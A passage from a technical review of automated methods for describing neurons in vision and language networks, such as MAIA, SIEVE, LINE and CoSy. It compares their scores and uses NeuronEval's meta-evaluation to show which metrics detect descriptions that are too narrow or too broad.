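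1. For each description of a neuron, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate it strongly and seven for unrelated images.
2. The prompts based on MAIA's, MILAN's and human experts' descriptions go into one pool of 42.
3. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts from the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the score compares the neuron's average activation on the two sets.

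Pooling the prompts helps expose omissions. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one description mentions only trains. The seven "unrelated" images for that description may then include one from a dog prompt based on another description, and that image may activate the neuron. This works only if at least one description mentions dogs.

The test covered 100 neurons from each of three networks. In the table, the first number is the average activation on images that fit the description and the second is the average on unrelated ones:

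| Descriptions from | ResNet-152 | DINO | CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 2.99 / 1.42 | 1.03 / −0.32 | 2.79 / 1.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.37 / 1.14 | 0.44 / −0.20 | 3.36 / 1.55 |
| MAIA | 3.50 / 1.33 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 3.41 / 1.75 |
| Human experts | 4.15 / 1.34 | 1.97 / −0.23 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

(For MAIA on DINO, the paper gives the second number as 0.54, but its own figures for the separate layers average −0.22.)

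Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA outperforms MILAN and is often on par with the experts. The experts described only a quarter of the neurons, so their averages aren't directly comparable with the others.

MAIA's advantage over CLIP-Dissect is much less clear. The difference between the two numbers is slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-152 (2.23 against 2.17) and on CLIP's encoder (1.81 against 1.66). When Shaham and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activations to stop the most active neurons from dominating, MAIA was slightly ahead on both, so the two methods seem tied on these networks. MAIA's experiments therefore gained little there over CLIP-Dissect, which describes a whole layer in minutes. MAIA clearly leads on DINO, but nearly all of its lead in the first number comes from 25 neurons in one layer, where it averaged 6.31 and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.81.

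### Neurons with known answers

Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions are known. Each is a program that combines Grounding DINO, a model that searches an image for whatever a text prompt names, with the segmentation model SAM. The neuron's activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that the concept is present. Some neurons detect one concept, such as stripes, and others detect either of two, such as trains or instruments. A third group detects a concept only when another is also present, such as a dog with a leash.

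Crowd workers saw the true description alongside descriptions from two methods and chose the one closer to it. They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time, human experts to MILAN 83% of the time, and MAIA to the experts 53% of the time. Only about 21 of the neurons had expert descriptions, too few to distinguish 53% from an even split. The concepts came from MILAN's training data, MILANNOTATIONS, which should have helped MILAN if anything.

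This test needs no generated images and no activation score, so its result can't come from MAIA exploiting either. But the synthetic neurons are easier to describe than real ones, because they detect only simple concepts that the segmentation tools can find, and each has a short, exact description. MAIA's instructions also ask it to join separate concepts with "OR", which is the form of the correct description for neurons that detect either of two things.

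The idea of testing on components with known behaviour comes from *FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark for text and numbers. It contains more than 2,000 functions, including mathematical formulas, operations on strings of letters, and factual relations such as country to capital. The functions most like neurons are 140 that each respond to words associated with one subject, and 60 that each respond to words associated with either of two subjects. The language model Vicuna-13B produces the responses. The 140 single-subject functions gave an average response of 0.85 to words that people had listed as related and 0.08 to unrelated words, so they behave roughly as described.

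To score a description, another model sees it together with three words and chooses the one the function should respond to. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues tested GPT-4 in three ways. It either chose its own inputs, received ten fixed examples, or received the examples and could then run further experiments:

| Functions | Own experiments | Fixed examples | Examples, then experiments |
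|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Factual relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Experimenting without examples worked badly for subjects because GPT-4 tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Once GPT-4 had examples, further experiments didn't raise the score for subjects but helped a lot with relations. MAIA's tool for finding strongly activating photographs addresses the problem of uninformative first tries by giving GPT-4V a starting point it might never have guessed.

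FIND also shows how much a score depends on the strictness of the test. GPT-4's descriptions of the string functions scored 0.82 when a model had to choose among three examples, but the code it wrote for the same functions reproduced their output in only 23% of cases. Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately.

### Select, Hypothesize and Verify

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* presents SIEVE, a method that replaces MAIA's open-ended experiments with a fixed procedure:

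1. **Select.** For each neuron, divide the 99th percentile of its activations by the median. Skip the neuron if the ratio is below 10, because it has no clear preference. Otherwise keep its 20 strongest images.
2. **Hypothesize.** Crop the images to the most active regions and group similar crops together. For each group, use CLIP to choose the two best-fitting descriptions from a list.
3. **Verify.** Generate images from each description with Stable Diffusion and measure how many of them activate the neuron strongly. Discard descriptions that score below the average.

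Grouping the crops lets the method return several descriptions for a neuron that responds to several things. The score in the last step is the Activation Rate, or AR. Let T be the activation that only 1% of the probing images exceed. Then

AR = (generated images with an activation above T) / (all generated images)

The method scores each description by its AR, which is precision measured on generated images. For one neuron in ResNet-18, it kept "curly dense coat", which had an AR of 0.98, and rejected "small round beards", which had an AR of 0.26. Because AR measures only precision, it can't show that a description is too narrow.

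The mean AR is also the main result in the comparison with older methods. The table shows it for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, together with the CLIP similarity between descriptions and class names in the final layer of the ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16. WWW is a 2024 method that also considers where a neuron is active and how it contributes to predictions. The last three methods chose from the same 3,000 common words:

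| Method | Mean AR, ResNet-50 | Class-name similarity, ResNet-50 | Class-name similarity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | 0.71 | – |
| MILAN | 46.1% | 0.72 | – |
| FALCON | 46.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| WWW | 50.2% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

SIEVE's AR on the ResNet-50 is about 1.5 times CLIP-Dissect's, but its final-layer scores are much closer to those of the older methods. On the transformer, SIEVE leads by 0.03 in CLIP similarity, but CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead in mpnet similarity when both methods used Broden's labels.

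Discarding the weakest descriptions raises the mean AR without improving any of the others. If five descriptions have rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, removing the two below the mean raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. This may still be useful to someone who prefers no description to a bad one, but a fair comparison would let every method discard its worst descriptions. Without the last step, SIEVE's mean AR was 72.9%, so the filter accounts for roughly half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect. Skipping neurons in the first step probably also helped.

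The older methods' rates are surprisingly high. Kopf and colleagues found that MILAN's descriptions of neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an average AUC of 0.44, no better than chance. A generated image counts towards AR only if it activates the neuron more strongly than at least 99% of the probing photographs, so if 46% of the images do so and the rest behave like ordinary photographs, AUC should be above 0.7. The image generator, the prompts or the choice of neurons must have made a large difference, so ARs from different studies shouldn't be compared.

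### LINE's scoreboard

LINE keeps a scoreboard of candidate descriptions and has a language model propose new ones based on the scores. Its search works as follows:

1. Measure the neuron's activation on 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. Put the five class names with the highest averages on the scoreboard, along with five random ones.
2. Generate five images of each with SDXL, and use the neuron's average activation on them as the score.
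3. Show the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, and ask for one new concept that generalises or combines the best ones.
4. Generate five images of the new concept, score it in the same way, and add it to the scoreboard.
5. After ten rounds, ask for a concept that summarises the top three. Score this as well, and return the highest-scoring concept on the scoreboard.

For the weightlifting neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. "Weightlifting" appeared in the third round and scored 1.46, but the final summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. In three of the ten rounds, Llama proposed a description already on the scoreboard. After finding "weightlifting", it kept proposing gym equipment, so the search never established whether the neuron responds to pool tables for a separate reason.

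On average, Llama proposed the winning description for 25% of neurons, and the other winners were ImageNet class names from the start. *LINE* compares the full method with three older ones and with a version that simply returns the best class name from the initial scoreboard. The averages cover 100 neurons in each of six networks:

| Measure | LINE | LINE without new proposals | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
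|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSy AUC | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| CoSy MAD | 3.71 | 3.01 | 2.74 | 1.81 | 2.06 |
| Correlation with SigLIP | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.041 |

CoSy's 2024 benchmark had added dataset labels to the older methods' word lists, but the comparison left them out. INVERT could therefore describe scene networks only with ImageNet class names, which probably explains part of its low score on those networks. A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code for transformers lowered its averages.

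Image generation takes 88% of LINE's computing time. LINE generates up to 105 images per neuron, five for each of 21 candidates, which is about twice as many as CoSy uses to score one description. At the speed Kopf and colleagues reported for CoSy, describing 2,048 neurons would take around 12 days on three V100 processors if no images were reused. Newer hardware or a smaller image generator would shorten this.

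### When the search resembles the test

A method that looks for text whose generated images activate a neuron will tend to score well on a test that does the same. The three methods differ in how closely the search matches the main test:

| Method | Used in the search | Used in the main test | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | ImageNet photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, with GPT-4V interpreting the activations | New DALL-E 3 images, average activation | Different generator and images, similar measure |
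| SIEVE | ImageNet photographs, then Stable Diffusion images and AR | Mean AR of the descriptions that pass | Same generator, images and measure |
| LINE | Five SDXL images per candidate, average activation | Fifty new SDXL images, AUC and MAD | Same generator, new images, nearly the same measure |

Selecting and evaluating descriptions on the same images inflates the score. Suppose every description has a true AR of 0.6 and the program generates ten images for each. By chance, some descriptions will score 0.4 and others 0.8. If the program keeps those that score at least 0.6 and averages their existing scores, the expected result is about 0.69, although all the descriptions are equally good.

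New images remove this effect but not the generator's biases. If SDXL's first five images have a misleading style, the next 50 probably will too. LINE's search score also ranks a single neuron's descriptions almost the same way MAD does.

MAIA's main test is more independent because DALL-E 3 draws the test images, while MAIA searches with a different generator. In another experiment, Shaham and colleagues let MAIA search with DALL-E 3 as well. The average activation on fitting images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP's encoder, but fell slightly on DINO. They conclude that better tools would improve MAIA. That may be true, but some of the gain could come from using the same generator for both the search and the test.

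SIEVE's descriptions of final-layer neurons can be checked against class names, without generated images. Adding the verification step raised CLIP similarity on the ResNet-50 from 0.766 to 0.791 and mpnet similarity from 0.419 to 0.455, so verification seems to remove some wrong descriptions. It is much less clear that SIEVE is better than CLIP-Dissect. With common words, SIEVE leads by less than 0.01 on both measures, and with Broden's labels, CLIP-Dissect leads by about 0.01. These gaps are no larger than the changes in SIEVE's own scores, up to 0.013, when the first step's cut-off moved from 10 to other values between 4 and 12.

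LINE's correlation with SigLIP also doesn't use generated images, and the search barely changes it. Adding the language model's proposals raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047, a difference about as large as the standard error. On three of the six networks, the correlation was higher without the proposals. *LINE* attributes the weak effect on correlation to its search score, which aligns with AUC and MAD but only weakly with correlation.

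The comparison with Describe-and-Dissect also changes. On the four convolutional networks, where the bug doesn't matter, LINE leads by about 0.12 in AUC, but the average correlations are 0.056 for LINE and 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE's overall correlation is still much higher than those of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so its descriptions aren't merely prompts that suit SDXL. Joining the top three concepts on LINE's scoreboard with "AND" raised the correlation on the ImageNet ResNet-18 from 0.057 to 0.097, which suggests that returning only the top concept discards useful information.

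SAND, a 2025 method by Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, separates the search from the test more clearly. It matches captions to strongly activating images, much as FALCON does, but its evaluation includes a precision test on generated images. The test resembles AR, but SAND doesn't use it to choose descriptions, so a high precision is better evidence for SAND than an equally high AR is for SIEVE.

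Another option is to edit real photographs. *LINE* reports an experiment in which an image editor removed the described object from photographs that activated a neuron. The activations of two neurons fell to almost zero without the volcano or the steam train. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or altered other things, so someone had to inspect the pictures by hand. Changes in resolution may also have lowered activations.

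A practical task can also show whether the experiments help. Shaham and colleagues trained a network to recognise four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against its own type of background. When they changed the backgrounds, the network's accuracy was 73.1%. MAIA tested 50 of the network's neurons and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only those neurons reached 83.7%, compared with 78.6% when MILAN's descriptions guided the choice and 75.7% for 22 neurons chosen by a standard statistical method. The experiment used a single network and unusually simple backgrounds, and it tested the choice of neurons more than the wording of their descriptions. But MAIA couldn't have gained this accuracy just by finding prompts that produce high activations.

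## NeuronEval and its tests of the metrics

When a language model proposed new descriptions, LINE's CoSy AUC rose but its correlation with SigLIP stayed almost unchanged. Whether the descriptions improved depends on which metric is more reliable, and more scores of the same kinds can't show that. Oikarinen and colleagues designed NeuronEval to test the metrics themselves, which they call meta-evaluation. They take a description they have reason to think is right, make it worse in a controlled way, and check whether the score falls.

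### One form for 19 studies

NeuronEval writes every score as a function of two lists:

score = s(a, c)

Here a is the activation vector and c is the concept vector. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations from 19 studies fit this form and differ in four choices: the metric s, the source of the concept vector, whether each entry stands for an image, a pixel or a token, and the set of inputs. Most of the procedures described so far can go into one table, including some that came later:

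| Procedure | Metric | Source of the concept vector | One entry per | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations | IoU | Annotators | Pixel | Broden |
| INVERT | AUC | Dataset labels | Image | ImageNet validation photographs |
| Ratings of the strongest images | Roughly recall | Crowd workers | Image | Strongly activating photographs |
| Ratings of sampled images | Correlation | Crowd workers, with or without SigLIP | Image | Weighted sample of photographs |
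| CoSy | AUC and MAD | Prompts | Image | Generated images and photographs |
| MAIA's main test | Roughly MAD | Prompts | Image | Generated images only |
| SIEVE's Activation Rate | Precision | Prompts | Image | Generated images, with a cut-off from photographs |
| Simulation for language models | Correlation on top-and-random samples | GPT-4's predictions | Token | Text excerpts |
| Linear Explanations | Correlation | SigLIP | Image | Validation photographs |

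Almost every pair of these procedures differs in at least one of the four choices, so a difference between their results could come from any of those choices. The table also makes it easier to combine parts of different procedures. For example, crowd workers could supply the concept vector for an AUC, and SigLIP could supply one for an IoU.

MILAN's BERTScore does not fit in the table because comparing two texts produces no concept vector. Studies that ask workers whether a description matches "most" of ten images fit only roughly, because the workers give one answer for the whole group. Oikarinen and colleagues regard this as a less precise way of asking about each image.

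### Deleting and adding labels

The two label tests generalize the toy example of the pet neuron. Suppose c is the concept vector of a correct description, with a 1 for each of the C images that show the concept and a 0 for each of the other n − C.

The Missing Labels test simulates a description that is too narrow by changing each 1 to a 0 with probability 0.5, so about half of the concept's images lose their label. The Extra Labels test simulates a description that is too broad by changing each 0 to a 1 with probability C/(n − C), which on average doubles the number of 1s. For an ImageNet class with 50 photographs among 50,000, the first test leaves about 25 labels, and the second adds about 50 wrong ones to the original 50.

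Oikarinen and colleagues scale each metric so that its values span a range of 1, and compute

Δs = score with changed labels − score with original labels

A metric counts as detecting the change if Δs is below −0.001, no matter how far below. Its result is the percentage of neurons for which it detects the change, and it passes if that percentage exceeds 90% on both tests, for real neurons and for idealised ones.

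The real neurons come from eight settings. Four use the output layer and a late hidden layer of networks trained on ImageNet or Places365. Two use bird photographs with annotated attributes such as wing colour. In one, the units belong to a concept bottleneck model, a network trained to predict the attributes before the species. In the other, they are linear probes, small classifiers that predict the attributes from CLIP's activations. The last two settings use the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, taking the output neurons for the 500 most common tokens.

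The output neurons and attribute detectors have a known correct concept. Hidden neurons don't, so Oikarinen and colleagues gave each one the dataset label with the highest IoU, as Network Dissection does. The correct concept for each idealised neuron is known because the neuron's activations equal the concept vector exactly. These concepts span five levels of rarity, from present in about half of all inputs to present in one of 10,000.

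### Which metrics pass

The 18 metrics include several that the earlier procedures didn't use. Accuracy is the share of images for which the neuron is active and the concept is present, or the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of images that activate the neuron and contain the concept, out of all those that activate it, and the share of images that do neither, out of all those that don't activate it. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values.

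Cosine similarity is Pearson correlation without subtracting the averages:

cosine = Σ aᵢcᵢ / √( Σ aᵢ² × Σ cᵢ² )

AUPRC stands for the area under the precision-recall curve. To compute it, a program ranks the images by how strongly the description applies to them. It then lowers a cut-off through the distinct values in the concept vector, and at each step j it computes the precision Pⱼ and the recall Rⱼ for the images at or above the cut-off. The area is

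AUPRC = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ

If four images have concept values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the neuron is active on the first and third, then a cut-off of 0.9 gives a recall of 1/2 and a precision of 1. Recall next increases at a cut-off of 0.4, where it reaches 1 and precision is 2/3. AUPRC is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.83. A description unrelated to the neuron would score about as high as the share of images that activate the neuron. That share is close to 0 for a rare concept, whereas chance for AUC is always 0.5.

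These are the averages for real neurons. "Swapped" marks the version of a metric that exchanges the roles of neuron and concept:

| Metric | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| AUPRC, swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
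| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fail |
| AUC, swapped | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| AUC, as in CoSy and INVERT | 52.8% | 100% | Fail |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy, swapped | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fail |
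| Spearman | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Recall scores exactly 0% on extra labels because adding a label can never lower it. Precision has the opposite weakness, but it scores 45.7% on missing labels instead of 0%. Deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average but moves it slightly up or down in any single trial, so a score near 50% is no better than chance. When Oikarinen and colleagues averaged 100 random deletions for each output neuron of a ViT-B/16, precision detected the change for only 39% of neurons and CoSy's type of AUC for only 14%.

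Of the five metrics that pass, only correlation and cosine score above 90% on both tests in all eight settings. The project page by Oikarinen and colleagues sets the pass mark at 90% in each setting, but the table's pass or fail results are based on averages across settings. On the output layer of the scene network, F1 and IoU detected missing labels for only 56.8% of neurons, and AUPRC for 84.4%.

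The low figure for F1 probably comes from the cut-off for calling a neuron active. Suppose 100 images show a scene and the neuron counts as active on only five of them. F1 is then 2 × 5/(5 + 100) = 0.095. After the deletion about 50 labels remain, and F1 is 2B/55, where B is the number of the five active images that keep their label. F1 falls if B is 2 or less and rises if B is 3 or more, and the two are equally likely. Anyone using F1 or IoU has to choose a sensible cut-off, which correlation doesn't require.

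### Why rare concepts cause the failures

The idealised neurons show a problem with AUC. For example, suppose a neuron activates equally on the 50 photographs of one class and on none of the other 49,950, so its concept is present in 0.1% of the images. With the correct labels, both AUC and IoU are 1.

Now delete 25 of the 50 labels. Each of the remaining 25 labelled images competes with 49,975 unlabelled ones. It beats the 49,950 that don't activate the neuron and ties with the 25 that lost their label, so

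AUC = (49,950 + 25/2) / 49,975 = 0.99975

The score falls by only 0.00025, although the description now misses half of what the neuron responds to. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, because the neuron is active and the concept is present in 25 images, and at least one of these is true in 50.

In general, if the concept is present in a share p of the images, the deletion lowers AUC by p/(4 − 2p). That is 0.026 for a concept in 10% of images, 0.0025 for one in 1%, and 0.00025 for one in 0.1%. IoU always falls by 0.5, because it ignores the images where neuron and concept are both absent. Correlation falls to √((1 − p)/(2 − p)), which is about 0.71 for any rare concept. (CoSy's own formula gives no credit for ties, which doubles the drop in AUC to 0.0005 in the example, still below the margin.)

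MAD has the same weakness. In the example, the average activation on labelled images stays at 1, while the average on the others rises from 0 to 25/49,975, or 0.0005. The 25 photographs without labels are too few to have much effect on an average over nearly 50,000 images.

The results for real neurons fit this explanation. In the two bird settings, where every attribute is present in at least 5% of the photographs, AUC detected the missing labels for all units and MAD for more than 95%. In the other six settings, AUC detected them for an average of 37% of units and MAD for 48%.

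These figures depend on the margin of 0.001. On the output layer of the ViT-B/16, AUC detected missing labels for 78% of neurons with a margin of 0.0001, 21% with 0.001 and 4% with 0.01. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that the exact margin is unimportant, since for any margin there is a concept rare enough to make AUC fail, whereas F1 falls by a third however rare the concept is. A very small margin would also be of little practical use, because the standard deviation of CoSy's AUC for "beer bottle" across random seeds was about 15 times the drop in the example.

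### Why top-and-random sampling fails

Correlation passes both tests when it covers all inputs, but not when it covers a top-and-random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated each unit most and 25 at random. Extra labels are scattered over the whole dataset, so they usually affect the score only if one of them lands on a randomly drawn input. When the extra labels cover 0.1% of the inputs, the probability of this is

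1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵ = 2.5%

In the simulation with idealised neurons, the score fell in 2.7% of cases, compared with 93% for a concept present in 10% of inputs. For rare concepts, a score computed on a top-and-random sample therefore behaves much like recall, because half of the sample consists of inputs that activate the neuron strongly and the other half almost never contains a counterexample.

This probably explains why Huang and colleagues found high error rates in confident explanations. The 300 GPT-2 XL neurons they sampled all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, but an explanation that is much too broad can score high on a sample with few counterexamples. Oversampling strong activations doesn't cause this problem if the program weights the inputs to correct for it, as in the crowd-rating study by Oikarinen and colleagues.

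### Real categories instead of random labels

Deleting random labels is a crude model of a narrow description. "Dalmatian" doesn't fit a random selection of dogs, since all the images it fits look alike. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with categories from WordNet. For about 400 units that stand for broad ImageNet categories, they replaced the correct category with its largest subcategory. For the 1,000 units that stand for single classes, they replaced the class with the smallest category containing it. These are some of the results:

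| Metric | Narrower, random | Narrower, WordNet | Broader, random | Broader, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
| IoU | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 51.6% | 54.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| MAD | 58.4% | 51.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 96.3% | 92.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 64.5% |

Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical. This is true of the verdicts in this table, but the balanced accuracy figure changed a great deal. AUC and MAD are also weak with real categories, so their weakness isn't an artefact of choosing labels at random.

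They also argue that most faulty descriptions are either too narrow or too broad. A description is too narrow if it names only one of several things a neuron responds to. "Bird" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. For a neuron that responds to flying birds and aeroplanes, "bird" has both faults, because it includes sitting birds and leaves out aeroplanes. The tests don't cover this case, but a metric that is insensitive to one of the faults would overrate the description.

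### Neurons with known concepts

A metric could detect both kinds of damage and still be bad at picking the right description from many candidates. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second kind of meta-evaluation on units with known concepts. They paired each of the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet classifier with every class name, which gave a million pairs, 1,000 of them correct. They then scored all the pairs with a metric, ranked them, and computed AUPRC. AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and about 0.001 if the scores are random. They set aside 5% of the neurons to choose cut-offs and other settings, and reported results for the rest.

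The paper gives the number of settings as ten in one place and eight in another. Ten is correct, because the published averages match the detailed results only when all ten are included. Eight of the ten concern images, and the averages for those eight are in the third column below. The last two columns show results for the same ImageNet transformer, first with only the 1,000 classes and then with 400 broader categories added both as units and as candidate descriptions:

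| Metric | All ten settings | Eight image settings | ImageNet classes | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 0.847 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Cosine | 0.867 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | 0.803 | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.762 | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| MAD | 0.695 | 0.637 | 0.999 | 0.187 |
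| Recall | 0.672 | 0.594 | 0.999 | 0.083 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.661 | 0.646 | 0.999 | 0.437 |

With only the single classes, almost any metric works, because no candidate is a narrower or broader version of the right answer. Once broader categories are included, "Dalmatian" gets nearly the same MAD as "dog" for a dog neuron, because the neuron responds to Dalmatians about as strongly as to other dogs. Recall doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad, so "dog" and "animal" both get perfect recall for a Dalmatian neuron.

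The figures for MAD don't apply directly to CoSy, because NeuronEval's version doesn't divide by the controls' standard deviation. Dividing could help in the known-concept test, which ranks pairs from different neurons together. CoSy's version might therefore do better than 0.695, but nobody has reported that result.

Correlation's first place also depends on having labels. In three settings on ImageNet and Places365, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the labels with SigLIP's estimates, which is closer to what happens with open-vocabulary descriptions. AUPRC came first and correlation second in all three. With the broader categories included, AUPRC scored 0.751 and correlation 0.703. One likely reason is that AUPRC uses only SigLIP's ranking of the images, so it doesn't matter if the probabilities are too high or too low. For a researcher who relies on such a model, AUPRC seems at least as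 good a choice as correlation.

### Can CoSy tell "Dalmatian" from "dog"?

The label tests apply CoSy's metrics as if to a labelled dataset, but CoSy's labels come from the prompts used to generate its images. This makes the problem with narrow descriptions worse, because CoSy uses the same control images for every description. Changing "dog" to "Dalmatian" therefore changes only the generated images.

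Take an idealised neuron that activates equally on every dog and on nothing else. ImageNet has 118 classes of dogs, so 5,900 of the 50,000 control photographs show one. Suppose that all 50 generated images for "dog" and for "Dalmatian" show dogs, and that 15 of the 50 for "animal" do. Counting ties as half, the scores are:

| Description | CoSy AUC | CoSy MAD |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| Dalmatian | 0.94 | 2.7 |
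| animal | 0.59 | 0.6 |

CoSy rejects "animal" but gives "Dalmatian" the same score as "dog". If SDXL drew Dalmatians more clearly than dogs in general, "Dalmatian" would even score higher. The rarity of the concept makes no difference here. On a labelled dataset, AUC would at least fall noticeably when a description missed most of a common concept, but in CoSy it doesn't fall at all.

Oikarinen and colleagues explain that CoSy can't simply switch to a metric that passes both tests, because it gives every control photograph a 0, including the 5,900 that show dogs. Even a perfect description's concept vector therefore lacks most of its labels. For a neuron that detects dogs, the IoU of "dog" is 50/5,950, or 0.008. The equally perfect description "Dalmatian" for a neuron that detects only Dalmatians would have an IoU of 50/100, or 0.5, because only 50 control photographs show one. IoU would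 penalise "dog" for the missing labels, and it would still give "Dalmatian" and "dog" the same score for the dog neuron.

AUC is much less affected, at 0.94 for the dog neuron and 0.9995 for the Dalmatian neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore consider metrics that ignore missing labels desirable for scores based on prompts, even though those metrics are unreliable by themselves. This defence suits AUC better than CoSy's MAD, which falls from 31.6 for the Dalmatian neuron to 2.7 for the dog neuron because the unlabelled dogs increase the standard deviation of the controls.

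Kopf and colleagues treat the right breadth for a description as an open question, which they don't claim CoSy settles, and suggest that the answer may depend on how the description is used. Someone who wants to apply one network to several kinds of images may learn more from "a round object" than from "a tennis ball". That is a good reason to want different descriptions in different situations, but it doesn't prevent a reader who sees a high score for "tennis ball" from concluding that the neuron doesn't respond to oranges.

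The two positions are compatible if one reads a high CoSy score as evidence only that the things named in the description activate the neuron. Other things may activate it too, because CoSy never checks what the strongly activating control photographs show.

### Adding the missing information

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest several ways to use generated images without this bias. The most practical is to pair precision on generated images with recall on natural ones and combine the two into F1. For the dog neuron, the results would be:

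| Description | Precision, generated | Recall, photographs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dalmatian | 1 | 50/5,900 = 0.008 | 0.02 |
| animal | 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 |

Crowd workers could provide the judgements needed for recall fairly cheaply, but they would have to see a random sample of all the photographs that activate the neuron, not just the ten that activate it most strongly.

Huang and colleagues used this combination for language models, measuring precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text. They used a model to label which passages fit the explanation, and they checked the generated sentences by hand, removing those that were wrong or ambiguous. The same check would be useful for images, since the combined score still depends on the generator. If SDXL drew mostly dogs for "animal", that description would have a precision close to 1 for a dog neuron, and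 the F1 score would no longer be low enough to rule it out.

Another option is to have a model such as SigLIP estimate how well the description fits every image, generated or natural. The control photographs of dogs would then have the right labels, and one could use correlation or AUPRC. This amounts to simulation on a larger set of images, so it would also be affected by the simulator's mistakes.

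Oikarinen and colleagues also combined metrics with opposite weaknesses by taking their harmonic mean, as F1 does with recall and precision. Combining the two versions of AUC passed both tests for idealised neurons, as did combining the two versions of balanced accuracy. On real neurons, the combined AUC scored 95.6% on the missing labels test for the output layer of a ViT-B/16, but 89.1% for a hidden layer of a ResNet-50, just below the pass mark.

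The combinations aren't always reliable. Recall combined with CoSy's type of AUC scored 0.89 on the known-concept test with ImageNet's labels but 0.008 with SigLIP's estimates. Oikarinen and colleagues say that the combinations need more study. The combinations also wouldn't be enough to fix CoSy, because calculating the swapped AUC requires knowing which control photographs fit the description.

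Later papers have followed these suggestions to varying degrees. For hidden neurons, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses only precision, while *LINE* reports the correlation with SigLIP's estimates alongside CoSy's scores. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which presents another method for labelling neurons, also uses both generated and real images. It reports the average activation on generated images, an AUC for separating them from random images, and the correlation with SigLIP's estimates on real photographs.

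Reporting these numbers side by side is less demanding than combining them into F1, but it helps identify descriptions that are accurate but too narrow. Such a description should have a high AUC and a low correlation. This pattern isn't proof, because the correlation could also be low if SigLIP recognises the concept poorly.

### A pass is only a minimum

Oikarinen and colleagues present the label tests as necessary conditions, so failing is a reason not to rely on a metric alone, but passing doesn't make a metric good. For example, cosine similarity passes both label tests and comes second on known concepts, but it depends on the neuron's average activation.

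Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the 20 images in 1,000 that show its concept and 0 on the rest. The correct description has a cosine of 1. Adding 1 to every activation lowers that cosine to 0.27, while a description that fits every image, such as "a picture", gets 0.99. The added constant carries no information about the images, and the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its biases. Correlation subtracts the average first, so the correct description still scores 1.

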